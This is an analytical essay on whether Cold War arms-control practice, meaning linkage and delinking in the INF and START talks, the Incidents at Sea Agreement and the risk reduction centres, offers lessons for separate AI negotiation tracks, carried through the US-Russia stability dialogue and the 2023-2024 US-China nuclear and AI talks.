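Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev presented a single package of proposals that would halve strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, and Washington would keep SDI tests in the laboratory.

Reagan was willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for five years, and for another five if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles by the end of the ten years. The Soviet Union would have lost its strongest weapons, land-based missiles, while the United States would have kept its advantage in bombers. Reagan also wanted to keep testing defences. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told the Americans that their offer required "an exceptional level of trust", according to the Soviet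 transcript quoted in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006). The meeting ended without an agreement, although the two sides had nearly agreed on intermediate-range missiles.

Reagan blamed the linkage, calling the single package "a major step backward" in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* and saying its purpose was to kill SDI. Gorbachev's own scientists had told him that the defences would probably never work, and that even if they did, decoys and extra warheads could defeat them cheaply. By 30 October Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton think this came too late, because the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his advisers. Even an earlier Soviet concession might not have been enough, since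 the American military opposed giving up ballistic missiles.

The Reykjavik meeting still helped later negotiations. A working group under the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, and the American adviser Paul Nitze talked through the night about strategic forces. Neither government formally accepted the figures discussed there, but according to Nazarkin they became the framework of the eventual treaty.

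### Gorbachev delinks the intermediate-range missiles

In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Soviet officials that the package could not succeed. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum urging him to "untie" it. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, says his argument was mainly about American politics. Reagan had less than two years left and the scandal had weakened him, so Yakovlev thought Moscow needed a bold offer to get any agreement. He also thought the offer would soften the European reaction to the new Soviet nuclear tests that were about to begin.

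The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, met the next day. Notes of the discussion appear in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). When a colleague asked what the Soviet Union would lose by taking its SS-20 intermediate-range missiles out of the package, Gorbachev answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." He also wondered whether he could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, told him the Americans wanted neither. By the end of the meeting Gorbachev had decided to untie the package.

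On 28 February the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, handed the Americans a statement that the Soviet Union would conclude a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe "without delay", but that any agreement on strategic arms would still depend on keeping weapons out of space. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) gives the statement in full.

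The INF Treaty took nine more months and several more Soviet concessions. Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles, to give up the missiles he had planned to keep in Asia, and to accept inspections more intrusive than some American officials had expected. He also gave up 239 new Oka missiles, although Soviet officials said their range was too short for the treaty to cover. His generals criticised him heavily for this. West Germany agreed to eliminate its own Pershing missiles, which had American warheads.

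Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

### Strategic arms and the remaining link

The strategic arms negotiation, which led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), remained stuck for almost two more years. Moscow would sign only if Washington also made a legally binding promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Washington offered seven at most, and the two sides disagreed about what should happen afterwards. At the December 1987 summit they agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for "a specified period" without naming one, which left the dispute unresolved. Nazarkin calls this a "lip-stick compromise", which the two sides interpreted differently.

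He had suggested an alternative to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in February 1986. The Soviet Union could sign START without the promise and declare that it would withdraw if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. This would replace a legal precondition for any missile cuts with a political warning. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. In September 1989, Shevardnadze presented the idea to Secretary of State James Baker at a meeting in Wyoming, which removed the obstacle that had blocked START since Reykjavik.

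Baker and Shevardnadze disagreed almost at once about what Shevardnadze had conceded. Baker called the Soviet move "unconditional", while Shevardnadze said that his government kept the right to leave START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*). In June 1991 the negotiators read out opposing statements, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reprints. The Soviets listed withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the "extraordinary events" that would justify leaving START, and the Americans said that this had no legal or military basis. Presidents George Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991 without resolving the disagreement.

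The strategic arms group also had to deal with other new weapons, and even after delinking, negotiators sometimes regulated a troublesome weapon through a promise made alongside the treaty. In May 1990 talks nearly broke down over whether the treaty's limits on air-launched cruise missiles should start at a range of 600 or 800 kilometres. The Americans were testing Tacit Rainbow, a missile with a range of 800 kilometres, which a 600-kilometre threshold would have covered. A few hours before he left Moscow, Baker solved the problem by promising that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead. The two governments left nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines out of the treaty, but each made a politically binding declaration that it would not deploy more than 880.

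Washington could also have created a link of its own. In 1990 its chief negotiator, Richard Burt, warned Baker against asking the Soviets to agree explicitly that the United States could test weapons in orbit. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, he called this "reverse linkage" because it would make Soviet acceptance of the broad interpretation a condition for START.

### What each side gave up and what stayed unregulated

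By delinking, Moscow gave up its main leverage against SDI and any binding promise that the ABM Treaty would last. Washington gave up much less, since it had wanted separate missile agreements from the beginning. But it had to sign START knowing that the Soviet Union claimed a right to withdraw, and it did not get the agreed move towards missile defences it had hoped for.

The defence and space group continued to meet, with about 20 American members and three Soviet ones. Nazarkin says the records of its meetings repeated one another and the discussion was "absolutely futile". In December 1989 eight leading Soviet scientists visited two American laboratories working on SDI, at Washington's invitation. The visit fascinated them but did not change the Soviet position. When START was signed, the two governments had still not agreed on which tests the ABM Treaty allowed or on any new rules for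 weapons in space.

Budget cuts and technical problems restrained SDI more than the talks did. They had already reduced the programme by 1989, and in January 1991 Bush redirected it towards defence against small attacks. Linkage may have added to the pressure in Congress, but the documents do not show that it did.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia did not use its claimed right to leave START. Nazarkin concludes that the two sides wasted a great deal of time on the issue and overestimated what missile defences could do. He was defending his own idea, but the dates support him. A ten-year promise not to leave the ABM Treaty, made when Bush and Gorbachev signed START, would have expired in 2001, so Moscow got at least as much time without the promise as it had demanded. Moscow could not have known this in 1989, though. Russia in 2002 was also much weaker than the Soviet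 Union had been, so its staying in START is weak evidence of how seriously to take the original warning.

The format of the talks was also only part of the reason for the two treaties. Gorbachev wanted agreements badly enough to accept unequal cuts and overrule opponents in his own government. A different Soviet leader might have separated the issues and still refused the American terms. The clearest evidence that linkage mattered is that the two sides had nearly agreed on INF terms at Reykjavik but did not conclude a treaty until Moscow separated those terms from SDI.

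### Agreements outside the main negotiation

The two navies had a simpler arrangement. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, and its ships began to disrupt American exercises, push against other vessels and shine lights at their crews. American ships sometimes did the same. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American aircraft carrier *Essex*. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal negotiations on the Incidents at Sea Agreement took less than seven months. The agreement prohibits certain manoeuvres, gives crews a list of signals and requires advance warning of dangerous activities. The navies must also meet every year to discuss violations.

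The agreement was separate from the strategic arms talks but benefited from them. The two governments signed it at the Moscow summit of May 1972, along with their first strategic arms agreements.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived the collapse of US–Soviet relations after the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the annual meeting in Moscow, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans went but skipped the more lavish social events, while the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy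 had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that both navies had changed their behaviour after complaints at these meetings.

The agreement did not end harassment. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) reports that the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. By 2016, Russian aircraft were again flying very close to American ships. The navies still kept using the meetings to discuss such cases, and they met in Moscow as late as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

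The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came out of a proposal by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. They wanted offices in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night, that would exchange warnings and discuss nuclear doctrine and nuclear terrorism. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to begin expert talks on the idea. Negotiators worked on it alongside the missile treaties, and the two governments signed the agreement in September 1987, while START was still tied to SDI.

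The centres were narrower in scope than the senators had hoped. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation wanted to limit them to nuclear matters. They became secure message lines, used mainly to send notices required by arms control agreements. This modest role made them easy to adapt, and governments later used them for other subjects, including cyber incidents. On 11 September 2001, after an attack cut the Pentagon's military link to Moscow, the American centre told its Russian counterpart that the US forces' higher alert was not directed at Russia.

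The separate line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and staff still tested it every two hours. But most of its messages had been sent under the New START nuclear treaty, and Russia stopped sending those in 2023. Hammer (2023) reported in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that Russian notifications would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level.

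Alberque and colleagues say that disputes over missile defence and trust defeated a more ambitious plan for a joint US–Russian centre to share launch data. More generally, they find that modest, clearly defined notification agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often failed.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

In the 1980s, a dispute over space-based missile defense, then a new technology, delayed an agreement on missiles. Advocates of a separate AI track now fear that missile disputes will delay an agreement on AI. The 1987 INF Treaty supports their advice to sign whatever is ready. But separation worked then because negotiators were able to agree on missiles, and the treaty set no rules for missile defense. Its success therefore does not show that separate AI talks would succeed.

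Parity also made delinking less dangerous for Moscow. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. A surprise attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 600, and a defence able to stop 100 would still let 500 through. The same defence might stop all 62 warheads China would have left after a similar attack. A country in China's position has better reason to insist on limits before signing anything, because a wrong guess about the technology could leave it unable to retaliate.

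In a related argument for the Stimson Center, Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, points out that the superpowers had similar forces, met at sea all over the world, and reached their agreements while relations were improving. Encounters between American and Chinese forces mostly take place near China. She is right that relations were improving when the agreements were reached, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the risk reduction centres both outlasted the good relations that produced them.

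Missiles could also be counted. A treaty could set a number for each side, and inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy an Oka missile. AI is software with many civilian uses, and War on the Rocks (2026) argues that this makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have. It adds that uncertainty about AI's military value makes them even warier of accepting limits.

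The usual reply is that SDI was also uncertain when governments negotiated over it. In 1985 it was a research programme, Gromyko himself recognised the problem of verifying limits on research, and experts on both sides disagreed about whether the weapons would ever work. The two governments still held talks and signed treaties on other weapons. This is a fair answer to the claim that governments cannot include an immature technology in nuclear talks, but a weaker answer to War on the Rocks, because the two governments never agreed on new limits for SDI.

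The comparison also fits some kinds of AI better than others. AI that could track every submarine or mobile launcher resembles SDI because it is a feared future capability that might undermine a second strike. But a government could improve tracking software unseen, whereas space weapons would have needed conspicuous tests in orbit. AI-guided drones resemble SDI less because they have already hit Russian bombers and radars. Moscow could leave SDI unregulated and wait to see whether it worked, but governments worried about these drones cannot do the same because the drones are already in use.

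The Incidents at Sea Agreement carries over more easily because its rules govern what a ship or aircraft does, whether or not a person is steering it. An uncrewed vessel can keep its distance or announce a dangerous exercise. Crews would need some new signals, and a commander could not discipline a machine that broke the rules. A naval channel also works only if both navies want to use it. Thornton reports that the US–China military meetings on avoiding incidents had stopped serving their purpose even before worsening relations ended them.

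## The US–Russia strategic stability dialogue and its collapse, 2021–2026

On 28 July 2021, almost thirty years after Bush and Gorbachev signed START, American and Russian diplomats met in Geneva to begin a new strategic stability dialogue. The two countries still had nearly equal nuclear forces, and both governments thought new technologies belonged in the talks. The delegations met three times in under six months, and then Russia invaded Ukraine.

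### Three meetings and two working groups

Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had announced the dialogue at a summit on 16 June. The three-paragraph *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (White House, 2021) describes the dialogue as "integrated" and its purpose as laying the groundwork for future arms control, but does not list the subjects to be integrated. The Trump administration had held similar talks with Moscow between 2017 and 2020 without agreeing to extend New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Biden and Putin then extended the treaty until February 2026, which gave them five years to negotiate a successor.

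Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led the delegations. As Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (2021), Washington wanted to limit Russia's new intercontinental weapons, cover all nuclear warheads, including short-range ones, and keep New START's limits. Moscow wanted a "new security equation" that would cover every weapon affecting strategic stability, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. This included American missile defences, which the Americans said, as usual, were meant for Iran and North Korea.

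In an August 2021 interview with Interfax, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for Russia's newest weapons and said Washington would get no unilateral concessions on them (*Deputy Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov*, 2021). Moscow had stopped making missile cuts depend on missile defence in 1989, but his position restored the link in a looser form. Ryabkov also wanted the dialogue to cover space and "other new technologies and capabilities", saying it would be incomplete without them. He was using strategic stability in its broad sense, which leaves room for AI.

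At the second meeting, on 30 September, the delegations agreed to form a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects. The groups were to begin work before the next full meeting. This was a small umbrella format in which the first group would consider what might follow New START and the second could take up weapons outside it.

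The groups seem to have achieved little. On 2 December Ryabkov said that the two sides were working on their agenda "in the most intensive way" (Arms Control Association, 2021), and on the same day Washington said the third meeting would not take place until 2022. Two weeks later Russia handed over draft treaties that would bar NATO from expanding eastward and limit its forces near Russia. *U.S., Russia Broaden Strategic Dialogue* (Kimball and Bugos, 2022) describes how the next meeting expanded to include these demands.

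The dialogue met in Geneva on 10 January 2022 for what the Americans called an "extraordinary session". Deputy Secretary of State Sherman explained that no meeting of experts had come first, according to IRIA's *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue takes place in Geneva*. The September plan had called for such meetings. The State Department's *Deputy Secretary Sherman's Participation in an Extraordinary Session* (2022) records that the Americans offered ideas for reciprocal steps on strategic stability but would not discuss European security without their allies.

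### Whether AI was on the agenda

Neither government mentioned AI in its official account of the July meeting. The State Department listed policy priorities, threats to strategic stability, prospects for nuclear arms control and the format of later sessions. The Russian foreign ministry's list was shorter and just as general. The evidence that AI came up is a briefing by an unnamed senior State Department official, who told reporters that the two sides had touched on space and on the strategic implications of AI and cyber policy. *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) and The Spokesman-Review's *US-Russia set 2nd round of strategic talks under Biden admin* (2021) both report the remark.

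Ryabkov confirmed only part of this. In TASS's *Russia, US launch cybersecurity dialogue, three rounds already held, says diplomat* (2021), he said the delegations had discussed digital technologies and cybersecurity but would not necessarily keep doing so in this format.

The evidence that the working groups would cover AI is weaker still. The joint statement of 30 September names the groups but lists no topics. The second group's subject, "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", could easily include AI, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) thought the dialogue might take up emerging technologies. But Bugos guessed that the group would cover hypersonic missiles, other long-range conventional weapons and tactical nuclear weapons. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, called for arms control to cover AI that September, but NATO was not a party to the talks, and the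 American arms control goals announced on the same day as his call did not include AI.

The official record does not establish that AI was on the agenda of either group. At most, it shows that an American official remembered some discussion of AI in July 2021. The dialogue is therefore a test of how an integrated agenda fares between near-equals. The closest thing to a test of a separate track is how the two governments handled cyber operations.

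### The cyber channels

The two governments first made arrangements for cyber incidents in June 2013. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three. The countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malware that appeared to come from each other's territory. Officials could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask formally about a serious incident. A new voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

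The second arrangement used the nuclear centres' communications line and staff but did not make cyber security a subject of nuclear negotiations. On 31 October 2016, Washington used this arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering with the American election. The message said that the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it, according to NBC Philadelphia.

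Such messages were rare. The American centre's log for 2017 to 2022, printed by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, lists 26 cyber notifications, including exchanges with European partners, and almost 12,900 notifications under New START. An emergency line can still be useful if it is seldom used. But Shakirov, in *Mutual Warning*, considers the 2013 measures poorly suited to the conflict that followed, and notes that attempts to write a cyber version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement failed. A captain can usually see whose ship has come too close, while the victim of a computer intrusion may not know who was responsible. A collision with a drone ship would be more like the naval incidents than like a computer intrusion.

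The 2021 summit also produced a separate track on cyber security. Oleg Khramov of the Russian Security Council and Anne Neuberger of the US National Security Council led a working group with its own delegations, which included diplomats and police officials. According to Shakirov, the group had met online four times by mid-July, before the stability dialogue first met.

The group's members disagreed about what it should discuss. The Americans wanted Russia to arrest the criminals behind ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Russians wanted a wider discussion that included protecting military command systems from attack. In practice the two governments divided the topic. The American official who briefed reporters in July said the cyber part of the stability talks was about nuclear weapons and strategic issues, not ransomware.

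The narrower channel got results. According to the PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, by September 2021 the two countries were again cooperating under a 1999 treaty on criminal cases, after the treaty had been almost dormant for years. On 14 January 2022, four days after the inconclusive session in Geneva, Russia announced the arrest of members of the REvil ransomware gang. One of the 14 people arrested had attacked Colonial Pipeline, causing a fuel crisis on the American east coast. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official welcomed the arrests and said they were "not related to what's happening with Russia and Ukraine".

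Up to that point, the case supports a separate track. The cyber group had its own mandate and produced results, while the stability dialogue had turned into an argument about NATO. But Moscow gave up much less by arresting criminals than it would have by limiting its weapons, so the format only partly explains the difference in results.

### After the invasion

| Channel | Before February 2022 | Afterwards |
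|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability dialogue | Three meetings | Washington broke it off after the invasion |
| Cyber working group | Regular contact from summer 2021 | The White House left in March 2022 |
| New START | Data exchanges and notifications, but no inspections since the pandemic began | Notifications continued until Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 |
| Risk reduction centres' line | Mostly New START messages | Still working in late 2023, mainly for missile launch notices and tests |

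The cyber group outlasted the stability dialogue by weeks at most. Interfax (2025) quotes Khramov as saying that the Americans left in March 2022. Shakirov adds that Russia had proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure but got no answer. Khramov is an interested party, but the Americans did not dispute who had stopped the contacts. Adlam's *The US won't cooperate with Russia on ransomware anymore* quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying that Russia was "engaged in a brutal and unjustified war" and that the ransomware channel was therefore inactive.

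The group's separate mandate gave it very little extra time because the dispute had nothing to do with cyber crime. Its leaders worked directly for the two presidents, and its usefulness depended on police and intelligence agencies choosing to help each other. A White House that was supporting Ukraine's defence had an obvious political reason to end that cooperation, however good the results.

Some exchanges under New START lasted longer, although they were at the centre of the nuclear relationship. The two countries swapped data on their strategic forces on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Hans Kristensen called this "nothing short of amazing" (quoted in Bugos 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notifications under the treaty and Russia sent 891, about as many as in earlier years.

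Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain that these notifications are in effect authorised in advance. The treaty fixes their format and occasion, and staff on duty send them without asking a minister each time, so a leader has to give an order to stop them. A working group, by contrast, meets again only if somebody decides to hold the next meeting, and officials can punish the other side simply by not deciding.

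Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Inspections had not resumed after the pandemic, and CSIS's *Russia Suspends New START and Increases Nuclear Risks* reports that Moscow had spent months delaying and cancelling inspections and treaty meetings. Washington kept sending its own notifications until June 2023 in the hope of bringing Russia back to the treaty. Apart from test messages, the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres continued to exchange only advance notice of ballistic missile launches, under a 1988 agreement. Both governments need these notices at least as much during a war, because a test mistaken for an attack could lead to a nuclear exchange.

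The UN cyber talks also continued. Shakirov reports that participants agreed on an interim report in July 2022, and credits the agreement to the dozens of countries besides the United States and Russia that wanted a result. Like the UN group on autonomous weapons, this forum could keep meeting when the two governments would not meet alone.

### Russia's linkage and the American offers

Before the war, Ryabkov argued for a single agenda mostly because of how weapons affect one another. Defences affect the value of missiles, and satellites affect both, so he did not want an agreement on one part of the balance that left the Americans free to improve another. After Biden and Putin spoke on 7 December 2021, mostly about Ukraine, Ryabkov wrote that the stability dialogue was still high on the agenda, although "closely interconnected with other issues".

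From 2023 Moscow made talks on nuclear limits depend on the war in Ukraine. It said it could reverse its suspension of New START if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine's defence, or at least made what Kirpekar quotes as "honest efforts toward general de-escalation". Rand cites this refusal to separate nuclear talks from other disputes as a warning about adding AI to them.

The Russian position has some logic. Inspections and notifications reveal where strategic weapons are, and Russia did not want to give that information to a government helping its enemy. Ukraine's later drone attacks on Russian nuclear forces made the worry more concrete. But the two governments wrote these rules for periods of distrust, and Russia kept sending launch notices, which shows that it could still separate arms control from the war when it wanted to.

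Washington had also linked the talks to Ukraine. Biden told Putin on 30 December 2021 that substantive progress required de-escalation. After the invasion, his administration ended the stability dialogue and the cyber group, a year before Russia suspended New START. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says Russia withdrew from the dialogue, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says Washington broke it off, which fits the order of events better.

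In June 2023, sixteen months into the war in Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered nuclear arms talks to Russia and China "without preconditions". He was asking Russia to treat the nuclear relationship as separate from Ukraine, which Washington had declined to do in 2022. Time reports that Washington also sent Moscow informal proposals and invited international observers to its Nevada nuclear test site to show that it was not testing. Asked about the proposals, Ryabkov said the situation was "not conducive to the exchange of notifications, even on such key issues".

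### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian deployed strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and the Quincy Institute had urged the Trump administration to accept and to ask for verification in return.

On 1 October 2026 Putin said that Russia was ready to return to negotiations on strategic arms, but Moscow had received no answer to its proposals, according to the Russian daily Vedomosti, in *Рябков* ("Ryabkov"). On 20 October Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for an urgent resumption of dialogue. But Ryabkov said that month that there was "no bilateral dialogue with the United States" and that he did not see the conditions for one. Contacts on arms control consisted of occasional conversations between senior officials at international events.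 In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

### Parity and the freedom to walk away

A single agenda suited Washington and Moscow because their nuclear arsenals were nearly equal. Each had weapons the other wanted to limit, and neither had so few that discussing its worries about sensors or AI would expose a fragile deterrent. They also had decades of practice in counting and inspecting each other's forces. Neither government seems likely to propose an "integrated" dialogue on the same terms to a rival with a tenth of its arsenal.

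The same equality made it easier to let the talks fail. Either country could lose 90 per cent of its warheads in a surprise attack and still have hundreds left. Neither needed a new agreement to be able to retaliate, so each could put Ukraine first and leave the nuclear limits for later. Gorbachev also had a secure deterrent in 1987, but he wanted a treaty badly enough to drop his own demand that the arms issues be settled as a package.

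A separate US–Russian group on military AI in 2021 would probably have ended with the cyber group, because it would have depended on the same two presidents and been just as easy to cancel. An agreement to report accidents involving autonomous weapons over the risk reduction centres' line would have had a better chance of surviving. The 2013 cyber arrangement is a precedent for adding a subject to that line without a nuclear treaty, and a notice that a drone ship has malfunctioned is useful to both sides in wartime. The agreement could not limit what the drones are for, and the governments would have to conclude it while they were still talking.

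## US–China talks in 2023 and 2024: one nuclear track, one AI track

US and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear weapons, and on 15 November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. The two channels had different delegations and calendars, but the same leaders oversaw both in the same political climate, so they are the closest thing so far to a controlled test of a separate AI track.

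The two governments held only one meeting on nuclear arms and one on AI before Biden left office in January 2025. China refused a second nuclear meeting, and the AI meeting turned into an argument about computer chips. Yet in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that concerns both nuclear arms and AI.

### The nuclear consultations and their suspension

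Biden and Xi had raised nuclear talks at a virtual summit in November 2021. Sullivan, the national security adviser, said afterwards that the two sides would look to begin discussing strategic stability. It took them two more years to hold a meeting, the first on arms control in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart led the American side and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese one.

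The two governments described the talks differently. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the State Department said it had pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, export controls, the biological and chemical weapons treaties, and outer space. Most of these subjects involve many countries, and none obliged Beijing to discuss its own arsenal. Neither government mentioned AI. A senior American official told Reuters the next day that the Chinese had given little detail about their forces and that Washington had learned nothing new.

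The United States proposed missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and space deconfliction, meaning arrangements to prevent dangerous incidents between the two countries' spacecraft (Liang and Kuramitsu, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, 2024). None of these measures would have limited warheads. Stewart pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) that a launch notification agreement would resemble one China already had with Russia. Beijing was therefore willing in principle to give such notifications, at least to a friendly government.

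By 1 May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive answer to the proposals. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington told Semafor that the countries with the largest arsenals should "significantly and substantially" reduce them, as Hammer (2024) reported in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*. On 17 July the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, gave a different reason, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had compromised the political atmosphere and that China would hold off on further consultations until Washington respected its "core interests" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

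Taiwan may not have been the original reason China refused to meet. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington approved after the November meeting: $300 million of military electronics and support in December, $75 million more in February, and $300 million of aircraft parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions in June. The June packages made up almost two-thirds of the total, and they came after China had refused to meet. The earlier sales, and the $2 billion in military financing that Congress approved in April, could have contributed to the refusal, but in May the embassy cited the size of arsenals. Beijing probably had little interest in these talks from the start, and the arms sales allowed it to present its reluctance to discuss its own forces as a protest about Taiwan.

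The State Department replied that China's decision undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race. But China kept other channels open. The two defence ministers had met in Singapore on 31 May with nuclear concerns on the agenda. More than a year later, the American proposals were still pending. Peach (2026) reports in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* that American and Chinese experts again suggested launch notices at a Track 2 dialogue in July 2025.

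### The AI talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the AI talks at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, but said little about what the talks were for. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that both the form and the substance were unclear. The White House spoke of the risks of advanced AI and of improving safety. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentioned neither risk nor safety. Some American experts hoped that the two countries would renounce AI control of nuclear weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), one former official called the likely agreements "low-hanging fruit".

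Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The table compares the people the two governments sent to each set of talks.

| | Nuclear consultations, November 2023 | AI talks, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders | Mallory Stewart, head of the State Department's arms control bureau | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology |
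| Chinese leaders | Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies in the official accounts | None | United States: White House, State Department, Commerce Department. China: science and industry ministries, state planning commission, internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |

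The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) mentioned nobody from the Pentagon or China's defence ministry. Most of the Chinese bodies it listed deal with technology, industry or the internet, and the US Commerce Department administers export controls. The delegations were well suited to arguing about chips but not about weapons.

The Americans nevertheless had military aims. According to The Washington Times (2024), they wanted to agree on a hierarchy of risks in military AI, to exchange information on how each country tests its systems, and to get China to commit to keeping humans involved in nuclear command.

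China had also set out its position on military AI in a December 2021 paper to the parties of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Beijing called on countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, keep weapon systems under human control, and not seek absolute military advantage. It warned that military AI could upset the strategic balance. The paper contained general principles but no specific rule for nuclear command.

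American hopes for Geneva faded quickly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article that draws on four participants, reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times, confirms the complaint, reporting that Chinese representatives took a firm stance against American "restrictions and suppression". The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account of the meeting and found very limited consensus and no material outcome.

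Chhabra said the following month that China had not accepted the American position on keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions. He also said the talks were not a place to negotiate American technology controls. Each government had therefore asked for something the other refused to discuss.

The chip complaint was more relevant to the AI talks than the Taiwan arms sales were to nuclear risk, though American officials tended to treat it as a diversion. Sullivan defended the controls as a way to stop advanced chips with national security uses from being used against the United States or its allies. If the controls are partly meant to slow Chinese military AI, a Chinese delegation can reasonably say that they belong in talks about military AI. Moscow argued similarly in the 1980s that it could not discuss missiles without discussing the defences meant to stop them.

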